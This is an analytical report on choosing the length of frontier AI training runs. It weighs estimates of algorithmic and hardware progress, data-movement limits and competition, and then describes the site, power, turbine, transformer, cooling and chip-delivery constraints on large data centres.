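Anson Ho's personal guess is higher still. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, he puts progress at a factor of about 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that his estimate might change from day to day. At a factor of 10 a year, a year-long run would get about half the effective compute of a run of the best length.

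The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It measures how fast the least training compute used to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average is about 60. Its estimate for the following year, which also takes other studies into account, is 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

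These figures describe how quickly followers can reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than training the best model in the world. A follower can train on the output of a larger model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. A developer trying to train the world's most capable model has no better model to copy. MIRI's rates would be right for deciding how long to train a low-cost imitation, but they probably overstate what a leading developer gains by waiting.

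### The case for a slower rate

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual improvements by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the innovations they tested together cut it 7.9-fold at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

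The switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brought larger gains the more compute a developer used. So did a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these gains to the compute budgets of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or a factor of about 2.1 a year. The two changes account for 88% of that total, measured in logarithms. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or 1.09 a year.

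This matters when deciding whether to wait, because a developer can switch to transformers only once. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the budget, so measured progress keeps rising even if nobody invents anything new. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger models improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A developer should compare next year's methods with the recipe it would use today, but most published rates of progress use a much older starting point.

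Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the related point that the apparent gain would have been far smaller if compute had not grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for estimates of how well research effort turns into better software, because compute and software improved together and are hard to separate in the data.

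The figure of 1.09 a year, which would make the best run about 31 months long and a year too short, is almost certainly too extreme. The transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 budgets spans several orders of magnitude. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning models that followed. Epoch AI estimates that these brought an improvement on some benchmarks equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare large jumps with small refinements in between. A developer planning a long run might therefore lose almost nothing by starting early, or might be four months into the run when an advance as large as the transformer appears.

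### Improvements that do not require waiting

Engineers can add better data during the run, so not every improvement has to be in place on the first day. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the change in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the change in public training data from 2019 to 2025. On a simple reading of their result, better data accounted for most of the progress of the pretraining era.

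The waiting formula can take this into account. Let d be the yearly rate of improvement in data that engineers can add as soon as they are ready, and r the combined rate of everything the developer fixes at the start. If better data improve only the training that comes after them, the best length is

ln(1 + d/r)/d

Suppose algorithmic progress is a factor of 3 a year and half of it, in logarithms, comes from such data. The best length then rises from 8.6 to 10.9 months. If all of it comes from such data, the best length is about 17 months (arithmetic). The effect is limited because late improvements make the end of the run more valuable than the beginning, and starting earlier only adds time at the beginning.

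### Which rate to plan with

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the estimates. It pools four of them to model whether AI research could speed itself up. Its central rate corresponds to a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. With hardware at 1.35, the formula then gives a best length of 9.8 months, with a range of 5 to 17 months. The paper's main source is again the cost of running models, so the figure is only a rough guide for training.

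A planner without better information could reasonably assume that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2 to 6 a year. At those rates, a one-year run gets 70% to 100% of the effective compute of a run of the best length, and a two-year run gets 17% to 74%. A two-year run would match a one-year run only if the rate were below about 1.5, and so far only the experiments on very small models suggest a rate that low.

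A large laboratory can do better by measuring the rate for its own recipe. It would train models of several sizes with last year's recipe and this year's, work out how much compute the newer recipe saves at each size, and check whether the saving grows with size. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that small experiments can mislead, because a method whose advantage grows with compute may look unimpressive, or even harmful, at the sizes a laboratory can practically test.

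## Reasons to train for longer or shorter than the model says

Epoch AI's formula compares a longer run on today's chips and methods with a shorter run on newer ones. It leaves out other factors developers have to consider, such as a shortage of chips or a rival that may release first. Some of these factors favour runs longer than the 8.6 months Epoch AI estimated in 2025, and others favour shorter runs.

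### A test against 95 past runs

In 2023 a student on a research programme that Epoch AI ran with the Harvard AI Safety Team compared the formula's limits with the lengths of actual training runs. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* began with 746 runs from Epoch AI's data and excluded all but 95, mostly because the records gave no duration. A newer rate of algorithmic progress than the original essay used had lowered the formula's limit to 9.96 months when it accounted for chips and algorithms, and to 5.4 months when it also accounted for budgets. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, which exceeded the 5.4-month limit but not the 9.96-month one.

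That verdict depends partly on whether run lengths include stoppages. The longest run in the data, from 2019, is recorded as exactly 180 days, which matches the active training time of OpenAI Five. Including stoppages, that run took 9.7 months, which would also exceed the 9.1-month limit for chips and budgets.

The student then checked whether developers choose training lengths the way the formula assumes. If they give up training time to get better chips, then among runs from the same year, the shorter ones should have more speed per dollar. This pattern appeared only in 2016, which had just four runs. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.54 years old and had about half the speed per dollar of the best on sale. People from EleutherAI, a group that trains openly published models, told the student that chips and methods were too hard to predict for anyone to plan around them this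 way. They also claimed that GPT-4's training took longer because OpenAI changed its hardware partway through.

These findings are better evidence about the field as a whole than about the largest developers. The student repeated the test on runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, where the chips were even older (three years on average), but GPT-4 used about 200,000 times that much compute. Large buyers now seem to move to new chips quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Nvidia's Blackwell generation has largely displaced the H100 and its successor, the H200, and one Blackwell model accounts for most of the AI computing capacity Nvidia sells.

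The student was more than 95% confident that the formula does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85% confident that it will not do so in future. The student instead extended the trend in each year's longest run, which gave 4,758 hours, or about 6.6 months, for 2030. This estimate is crude because the data contain far more runs from 2019–2022 than from earlier years, and a larger sample tends to have a longer maximum even if nothing else has changed.

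Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper bound. He expects a limit of about a year to roughly hold, at least while chips and algorithms keep improving as fast as they have. As he understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later.

The two sides disagree less than the title of the student's post suggests, because the student also found most of the limits plausible. The formula's upper bound on training time still holds if it ignores developers' haste, which only shortens runs, but a developer with a reason to train for longer could exceed it.

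### Chips that improve in steps and keep their value

The student had two main objections to the formula's assumptions. One is that chips improve in steps, with a new generation every one to two years, rather than a little every day. Most runs therefore begin and end within one generation, and delaying the start by a few months usually doesn't get the developer better chips.

Epoch AI answered in its 2025 update that allowing for such steps would probably not change its conclusions much. Arithmetic supports this for the average run. If no better chip is due and algorithms improve threefold a year, the best length rises only from 8.6 to 10.9 months, because most of the gain from waiting comes from algorithms.

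The date of the next chip can matter a great deal for a particular run. Suppose chips improve in a single step every two years, by a factor of 1.82 (the same average pace as 1.35 a year). A developer planning a year-long run considers starting three months later with the same end date. The delay would cut training time by a quarter, but better algorithms would make training 1.32 times as efficient, leaving 99% of the original effective compute. If the new chip became available during those three months, the later run would have 180% of the original effective compute. A planner who has the supplier's delivery dates should therefore use them instead of an average rate.

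The other objection is that the formula counts the chips' whole price against one model, when a company that buys chips shortly before its deadline can use them for years afterwards or rent them out. Buying late is therefore much less wasteful than the formula implies, which favours shorter runs.

A developer able to rent any number of chips at a fixed hourly price would wait until the last day and use the newest ones, because 100,000 chips for one day would cost the same as 1,000 chips for 100 days. The student pointed out that this is impossible, because training cannot be divided among an unlimited number of chips. Rents can also rise. FutureParty, a newsletter and not a strong source, reported that rental prices for Blackwell chips had nearly doubled during the recent shortage. If rents doubled over a year while algorithms improved threefold, a dollar would still buy 1.5 times as much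 effective compute at the end of the year, but only if the developer could find the chips.

### When a developer cannot get more chips

A developer still waiting for a data centre or a power connection can get more compute from its cluster only by training for longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about 5 times a year. To keep up that pace at the largest single site, runs would have to become 1.5 times as long each year, going from three months to a year in a little over three years.

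Developers can also close the gap by training across several sites, as Epoch AI reports that Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Or they can take a larger share of the world's chips, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Neither can go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that for scaling to continue, the whole industry, which already spends nearly $1 trillion a year, would have to build faster.

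Serving customers takes the same chips as training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic tightened subscribers' limits at peak hours and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant grew.

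A company that is short of chips may find it easier to set aside a quarter of them for a year than all of them for three months. Both plans use the same number of chip-days, but the second would leave no chips to serve customers for those three months. Shortages can therefore favour long runs on part of a cluster, even though they also make every chip-day more expensive.

### How data movement limits the number of chips

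A developer with ten times as many chips may not be able to finish ten times as fast, because the chips may spend too much time waiting for data. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) mathematically models how large a run can become before this happens.

The chips have to finish one training step, in which they process a batch of data together, before the next can begin. Engineers divide the work of a step in four ways:

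- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a different part of the batch.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the network to different chips.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the tables of numbers (matrices) within a layer into pieces.
- Expert parallelism applies to models made of many specialised sub-networks and places these on different chips.

Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism across 4,096 chips.

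Splitting a step across more chips gives each chip a smaller piece of work. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length d takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes, so halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices with sides of about 900 to keep its arithmetic units fully used. With smaller matrices, memory speed limits the chip, and the links between servers usually become a bottleneck even sooner.

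Larger batches would give every chip more work. But each batch is used only to estimate the best direction in which to adjust the parameters, and beyond the critical batch size the estimate is already good enough that extra data adds little. The developer would then do better to take more steps.

Larger models also need more steps. By a common rule, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute, so a model with twice the parameters needs twice the data. If the run still has to finish in three months and the batch size cannot grow as fast as the data, each step must take less time.

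Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run on H100s can reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A developer who accepts lower efficiency can go up to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Beyond that, no number of chips would be enough to finish in three months, because there is a small delay (latency) whenever chips exchange results or start a new calculation.

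Epoch AI works through this upper limit with a delay of 9 microseconds and a network of 120 layers. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so a step takes at least

4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

About 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the run can process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

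Both limits grow with the square of the run's length. A run four times as long allows four times as many steps and so four times as much data, which suits a model with four times the parameters. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so it rises 16-fold. The first row below gives the estimates for three months, and the other rows scale them up to longer runs with the same batch size and number of layers.

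| Length of run | Utilisation begins to fall (FLOP) | No number of chips is enough (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 6 months | 8 × 10²⁸ | 8 × 10³¹ |
| 9 months | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10³² |
| 12 months | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10³² |

The year-long run at the efficient limit would use 16 times as much compute as the three-month run over four times as many days, so it would use four times as many chips. Training for longer therefore lets a developer use more chips efficiently and get more work out of each one.

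This reason for long runs will matter more in a few years. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one fortieth of the data-movement limit for a three-month run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach that limit about 2.3 years after Grok 4, and lengthening them to a year would delay this by another 1.7 years. Epoch AI estimates that a single large campus in 2030 could have enough power for runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A three-month run could reach its data-movement limit well below the top of that range, while a year-long run would stay just under its higher limit even at the top.

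The limits are very rough because the formulas square several uncertain quantities. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust the results only to within one or two orders of magnitude. Their most important assumption is about how fast the critical batch size grows with the model. Under the more favourable rule that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported, utilisation would not fall until about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Money would run out long before that, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

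For a model of a given size, the limit on speed can come much earlier. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) examines how to train against a deadline when the developer has to reuse its data. For a model of 70 billion parameters, it projects that splitting the model over eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times as fast, and that splitting it further would not help. At that speed, a year-long run would take 3.2 months but use about twice as much chip time. Larger batches also let the developer use more chips, but with repeated data they eventually made the results worse.

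### Rivals, uncertainty and faster research

Competition favours shorter runs. A developer that trains for a year gets no new model from those chips until the run ends, while its rivals may release several. The benefit of continuing also shrinks. Extending a run from three months to six doubles its compute, but extending it from nine to twelve adds only a third. If each extra quarter of delay loses the developer about the same number of customers, it will stop well before the formula's limit.

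In Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla compares a very long run to the public project to sequence human DNA in the 1990s. He recalls that the project lost to a rival that started years later with better technology, but the two finished their first drafts at about the same time, after the rival had pushed the public project to speed up. Sevilla had a ten-year training run in mind, and the comparison fits that better than a one-year run.

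Uncertainty is another reason to keep runs short. Sevilla also recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explaining that developers do not want a very long run to go badly wrong. They prefer to increase the scale gradually and learn from each model which techniques still work. *The longest training run* draws a similar point from investing, where someone unsure about the future should avoid tying up money in long projects.

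Methods may also improve faster during the run than they did when the developer chose its length, especially if AI systems begin to do much of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. This measures usage, and training methods need not improve as quickly. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists automated research among the most credible reasons current trends could break, but it also lists shortages of chips and energy, which would be a reason to train for longer.

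### One year-long run or several short ones

Suppose a developer has a fixed cluster and wants its best model ready in twelve months. It can train one model for the whole year, or use the cluster for other models first and start the main run later, with the same chips but better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 a year, a three-month run that starts nine months later has a quarter of the compute, but its algorithms are 3^0.75, or 2.28, times as efficient. Its effective compute is therefore 2.28/4, or 57%, of the year-long run's.

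The next table gives the same calculation for other starting dates and for the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress. Every run ends at month 12, and the percentages are shares of the year-long run's effective compute.

| Start of main run | Length | Three-month models trained first | Progress of 2× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 months | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
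| Month 3 | 9 months | 1 | 89% | 99% | 117% |
| Month 6 | 6 months | 2 | 71% | 87% | 122% |
| Month 9 | 3 months | 3 | 42% | 57% | 96% |

At a factor of 3 a year, the three earlier models in the last row would have 25%, 33% and 43% of the year-long run's effective compute. They would be weaker, but the developer could release them at months 3, 6 and 9, earn money from them and correct its mistakes each time.

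If two developers with equal clusters kept to these plans, each would lead for part of the time. The developer with year-long runs would have nothing new until month 12, when it would move clearly ahead. The developer with three-month runs would have 99% of its rival's effective compute at month 18 and 30% more at month 21. The rival would lead again at month 24, when its second year-long run finished. Long runs suit a developer that cares more about having the strongest model than about always having a recent one.

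The calculation assumes that the chips move from one run to the next without a gap and that the long run keeps its original recipe to the end. Gaps between runs, or improvements made during training, would favour the long run. A serious failure late in the year would set the long run back far more than a short one. Faster research would also favour the short runs. If algorithmic progress rose from 3x to 10x a year at month 6, the last three-month run would reach 77% of the year-long run's effective compute instead of 57%.

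At the central rate, a nine-month run loses only 1% compared with a full-year run. A developer could spend the first three months training a smaller model with nearly the same recipe and find some of the recipe's faults before committing the cluster to the main run.

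## Securing the site, the power and the chips

A training run can begin only once its chips are in a finished building with enough electricity and cooling. If a developer has to build its own site, the wait depends more on how early someone reserved the power equipment than on construction.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt (GW) of total facility power at 1 to 3.6 years for large US sites. About 770 megawatts (MW) of that gigawatt is IT power, which runs the computing hardware, and the rest goes to cooling and other overheads. Some of these times were projections, including the shortest, xAI's own target of 12 months for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis.

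The range leaves out the time before construction. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show crews clearing land or building, and by then a developer may have spent years finding the site and ordering equipment. The sample also favours projects that succeed, since a planned site enters the database only if construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will scale back or never build 51% of the giant projects they proposed between 2021 and 2024.

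### Two sites from cleared land to working chips

Colossus 2, now owned by SpaceXAI, is among the fastest sites on record, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is among the slowest. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). Months are measured from the start of land clearing, and megawatts refer to IT power.

| Milestone | Colossus 2 | Fairwater Wisconsin |
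|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 28 February 2025 | 14 July 2023 |
| Cooling for the first chips in place | 8 September 2025 (month 6) | 26 September 2025 (month 26) |
| First chips running | 19 October 2025 (month 8), 239 MW | 16 April 2026 (month 33), 369 MW |
| Second stage | 6 April 2026 (month 13), 490 MW | 20 February 2027, projected (month 43), 737 MW |
| Third stage | 15 June 2026 (month 15), 946 MW | None planned before completion |
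| Completion as now planned | 25 February 2027, projected (month 24), 1,531 MW | 13 May 2028, projected (month 58), 2,263 MW |

Colossus 2 already had a building when the work began. xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites SemiAnalysis figures of six months to reach 200 MW, compared with about 15 months for sites by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The six-month figure covers the time until the cooling was in place, and the chips started about six weeks later. SemiAnalysis also thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months after the first 200 MW, but it took between seven and nine months.

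At Fairwater, the first building began running almost seven months after the cooling looked complete. Microsoft still called the opening early, and w.media's *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports its claim that the site is "fully operational". That claim can only describe the first phase, because Epoch AI expects ten more buildings. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft's $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the campus began with 315 acres and later gained approval for another 1,000. A developer renting space at such a campus needs to know which building it will get and how many megawatts will be available there on the first day.

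The slow end of Epoch AI's range, 3.6 years, is exactly the time from land clearing at Fairwater to the projected opening of its second building, so the figure may come from this site. If so, it now looks too short, because the two buildings will have 737 MW of IT power, or roughly 0.9 to 1 GW with cooling, and the campus may not clearly pass a gigawatt until 2028.

Other forecasts that Epoch AI made in November 2025 have also proved too early. It expected Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt in February 2026, but the site did so between April and June. It expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach a gigawatt in May, but in late November 2026 it still put the site at 676 MW of IT power, which is probably short of a gigawatt even with cooling. Fairwater's first phase came a month later than forecast, and the whole campus is now expected to be complete in May 2028 instead of September 2027. A planner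 relying on such a date should allow at least three more months for a building close to completion, and much more for a later phase.

### Which steps can overlap

Colossus 2 could open in eight months because much of the work went on at the same time. The table shows which steps can overlap and where a delay is likely to appear first.

| Step | What can go on at the same time | Likely first sign of delay |
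|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | Talks with the utility, reservations for turbines and transformers | The authority postpones a hearing or asks for new studies |
| Grid connection or generators | Construction of the building | The utility moves the date of its study or substation |
| Transformers and switchgear | Construction, chip production | The factory moves the production slot |
| Building and cooling | Chip production | The roof or chillers fall behind the plan |
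| Chips | All construction up to fitting out | The supplier ships smaller batches than agreed |
| Installation and acceptance tests | Fitting out of later halls | Engineers keep replacing parts and repeating tests |

### Land and permits

Developers choose sites mainly for their power supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to produce an answer than the network takes to deliver it. Distance matters even less for a training run. Companies therefore favour places such as Texas, which has plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation.

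Land is cheap compared with the rest of a campus. Microsoft paid $43 million for 160 acres next to Fairwater in 2025, about 0.05% of the $85.7 billion that Epoch AI expects the finished campus to cost. A developer can therefore afford to buy or reserve several sites in case one fails to get approval.

Money helps less with getting approval to build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW each in the first half of 2026, and describes growing local opposition and new legislation. The town of Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres, although OpenAI's Stargate programme has a small one under way there. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Stromhunger* (October 2026) that there were halts on new data centres in parts of the United States.

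How much a halt in permitting delays a project depends on how far the project has got. If an authority stops issuing permits for six months, a developer still waiting for one loses up to six months, while a developer with all its permits loses no time and may find it easier to get electricians and equipment. Developers therefore have reason to apply early, and for more than the first phase needs. Microsoft received approval for 15 more buildings at Fairwater in early 2026, before the site's first building was running.

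Permits also limit the choice of generators. US air-pollution rules put heavy requirements on any site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and a gigawatt of diesel generators could exceed that limit within hours. These sites therefore use diesel only in emergencies.

### Grid connections and gas turbines

The utility has to study each large connection and often build new lines or substations for it. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports waits of more than four years for a connection in several major markets. US regulators have moved to speed up connections for data centres, but faster approvals do not relieve the equipment shortage.

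The usual alternative is to burn natural gas on site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of the programme's seven US sites will do so, which probably saves time but makes them more expensive. But large gas turbines also have a waiting list. Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reported that the manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in mid-2026 and had sold more than half of its slots for 2031.

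The 116 GW, often called an order backlog, includes slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule before the customer places a firm order. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW on the same measure in September 2025, so the total almost doubled in nine months. By October 2026 the company expected the total to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026).

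The delivery dates fit the company's production plans. GE Vernova can make about 20 GW a year and plans to reach 30 GW in 2030. At the current rate, it would deliver 70 GW from mid-2026 to the end of 2029, followed by 30 GW in 2030. That would leave 16 GW for 2031, just over half of that year's production.

Other manufacturers are not much quicker. Jaffe puts the wait for Siemens Energy at about three years. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports waits of five years or more and says Mitsubishi is now signing contracts for delivery in 2031–34. A developer that joined one of these queues in early 2027 could expect its large turbines between 2030 and 2034.

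### How sites open before the queues clear

Queue times apply to new customers. Sites opening now use equipment that someone ordered years ago or found elsewhere. The laboratory in the earlier example has only 18 months between its decision and the start of its main run, so it could not join these queues and build a large site from scratch in time. It would have to find power that already exists or that another company has reserved.

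One way to shorten the wait is to take over a project. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft took up 900 MW next door with the same builder, Crusoe. Utilities also pay to reserve factory slots for equipment long before anyone has approved the project. These reservations cost money even if the project fails, but they may be worthwhile because it is easier to give up an unwanted slot than to get one at the last minute. The Next Web notes that some buyers book the same equipment with several suppliers, so the shortage may be smaller than the order books suggest, and slots may come free.

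xAI relied on small generators. Its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, took 122 days to build, by the company's own account in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, after others had told it to expect 24 months. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects for data centres, records mobile generators arriving there in June 2024 and the first cluster receiving power that September. For the later expansion, xAI rented turbines, bought batteries ($430 million worth from Tesla in 2025) and ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from Doosan, a Korean manufacturer.

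This shortcut works for only a few developers at a time. According to Cleanview's figures, xAI's main rental partner committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, or 67% of its order book, so the next customer would have found little left. Small generators also usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large power plant, which matters more the longer a run lasts.

Existing grid capacity is cheaper where it can be found. Colossus 1 has 300 MW from the grid, and at Lordstown a neighbouring factory already has a substation. A developer can also offer to cut its consumption at times of peak demand in return for power the site could not otherwise have had. According to Epoch AI, these cuts apply 1% to 5% of the time, or about 4 to 18 days a year.

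Many sites combine these methods. Abilene began with on-site gas turbines and added a grid connection to expand. For a run of a year or more, the developer has to consider how a change in power supply would affect the run, since the changeover could happen during training.

### Transformers and switchgear

A site with a power source still needs transformers, which lower the voltage from the grid or raise it from a generator, and switchgear, which directs the current and isolates faults. The Next Web, citing unnamed industry trackers, reports an average US wait of about 128 weeks for large power transformers and three to five years for the biggest. Some suppliers are sold out of switchgear through 2028.

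The average wait of 128 weeks is about 29 months, which is within the 24 to 30 months that the same article gives as normal before the boom. Judging by these figures together, waits seem to have lengthened mainly for the biggest units. However, the figures may cover different kinds of transformer, and none comes from a manufacturer. A planner should treat 128 weeks as a rough guide and get a written date for the exact model.

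Manufacturers' sales are clearer evidence that demand has jumped. GE Vernova said that data centres bought more electrical equipment in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before*). New factories will add supply slowly. Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia, for instance, is due to open in 2028.

Developers can shorten the wait by choosing equipment the factory already makes for other customers, or by buying a reserved production slot from a cancelled project. They can also open the site in stages, so that the first building needs only part of the equipment. Staging helps a run that can start smaller and add chips later, but it is a poor solution for one that needs the whole cluster on its first day.

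### Buildings and cooling

Epoch AI assumes that the later buildings at Fairwater take two years on average. By default, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to operation, for fitting out the interior, installing server racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power is not ready by then, it uses a later date.

AI servers need liquid cooling because they are packed so densely. A rack of 72 Nvidia processors uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres. Liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside. A cluster can use only as much power as its chillers can remove the heat from. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed cooling for only 350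 megawatts.

A year-long run has to operate through the summer, which a three-month run can avoid. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, will need about 2 GW in total for 1.4 GW of computing hardware, because the climate is hot and the closed-loop cooling system saves water but uses more electricity. A developer that accepts a site in October has not yet seen how its cooling performs in July.

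### Chips, packaging and memory

An order for AI chips passes through several factories. One makes the processors on discs of silicon, which takes months. Others make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data. A packaging plant joins the processor to the memory, and a server maker assembles the racks. A shortage at any of these factories holds up the finished chips, even if the others have spare capacity.

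Large buyers negotiate delivery dates in private, so the public knows much less about waits for chips than about waits for turbines. Colossus 2 gives some idea of the deliveries a well-placed buyer could get. It had about 110,000 processors of one Blackwell model running in October 2025, about 110,000 of a newer model by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more of the newer model by June. The chips for one large site can therefore arrive across eight months and include two models. A developer that wants a single model for the whole run should specify that in the contract, along with a delivery date for each batch.

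Chips are also the most expensive part of the site. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of servers at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If new chips offer 1.35 times as much speed per dollar each year, matching that hardware a year later would cost about $22 billion. Hardware that sits idle because a transformer or chiller is missing therefore loses roughly $650 million in value a month. An empty building is much cheaper to hold, so a planner who has to choose should have the building ready before the chips arrive.

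Power can also be ready before the rest of the site. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) forecasts that new power stations will be able to supply 1.8 GW to Meta's site in Louisiana from December 2026, but that the first phase of the site will not run until January 2028.

### Installation and acceptance tests

Epoch AI assumes about three months between the sale of chips and their first use. When the racks arrive, technicians connect them to power, cooling and the network. The developer then has to check that the cluster works before accepting delivery or starting to pay the full rent. A cluster of 110,000 processors has about 1,500 racks of 72 processors each, and many more cables and connectors, so a few faults are almost certain.

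Acceptance tests normally start with single servers and work up to the whole cluster. Engineers first run each server at full load for hours or days, so that weak chips, memory and power supplies fail before training starts. They then measure the speed of the links within each rack and between racks. Next, they have larger and larger groups of processors exchange and add up results, as they would during training. Finally, they train a model whose results they already know, and compare the training speed and error with those from an older cluster.

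The last tests matter most for a long run. Because the chips train in step, one slow link can slow down thousands of processors without causing an error message. If the cluster runs 2% below its proper speed, a year-long run loses about a week.

Engineers can test the first racks while technicians are still installing others, but they can't test the whole cluster until the last batch is in place. The cheapest way to save time is to agree in advance on the speeds the cluster must reach and on who pays for repairs. Skipping tests saves a few weeks at the start, but the faults then appear during the main run, when every stoppage idles the entire cluster.

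### Larger sites will probably not open before late 2027

A developer that needs more chips than today's largest site has may have to wait for a larger one. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected no data centre to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Its later estimates support this. The table gives each site's capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would together match its peak speed.

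| Site | Owner | H100 equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.5 million | November 2026 |
| Colossus 2, as planned | SpaceXAI | 1.8 million | February 2027 |
| Goodnight | Google DeepMind | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not listed | 3.5 million | November 2027 |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 4.1 million | January 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 4.5 million | May 2028 |

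Goodnight would be only about 10% larger than Colossus 2, so the first clearly larger site is QTS Cedar Rapids, which may already be late. Epoch AI had projected that it would have almost 1 million H100 equivalents by mid-November 2026, but at the end of that month it was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000.

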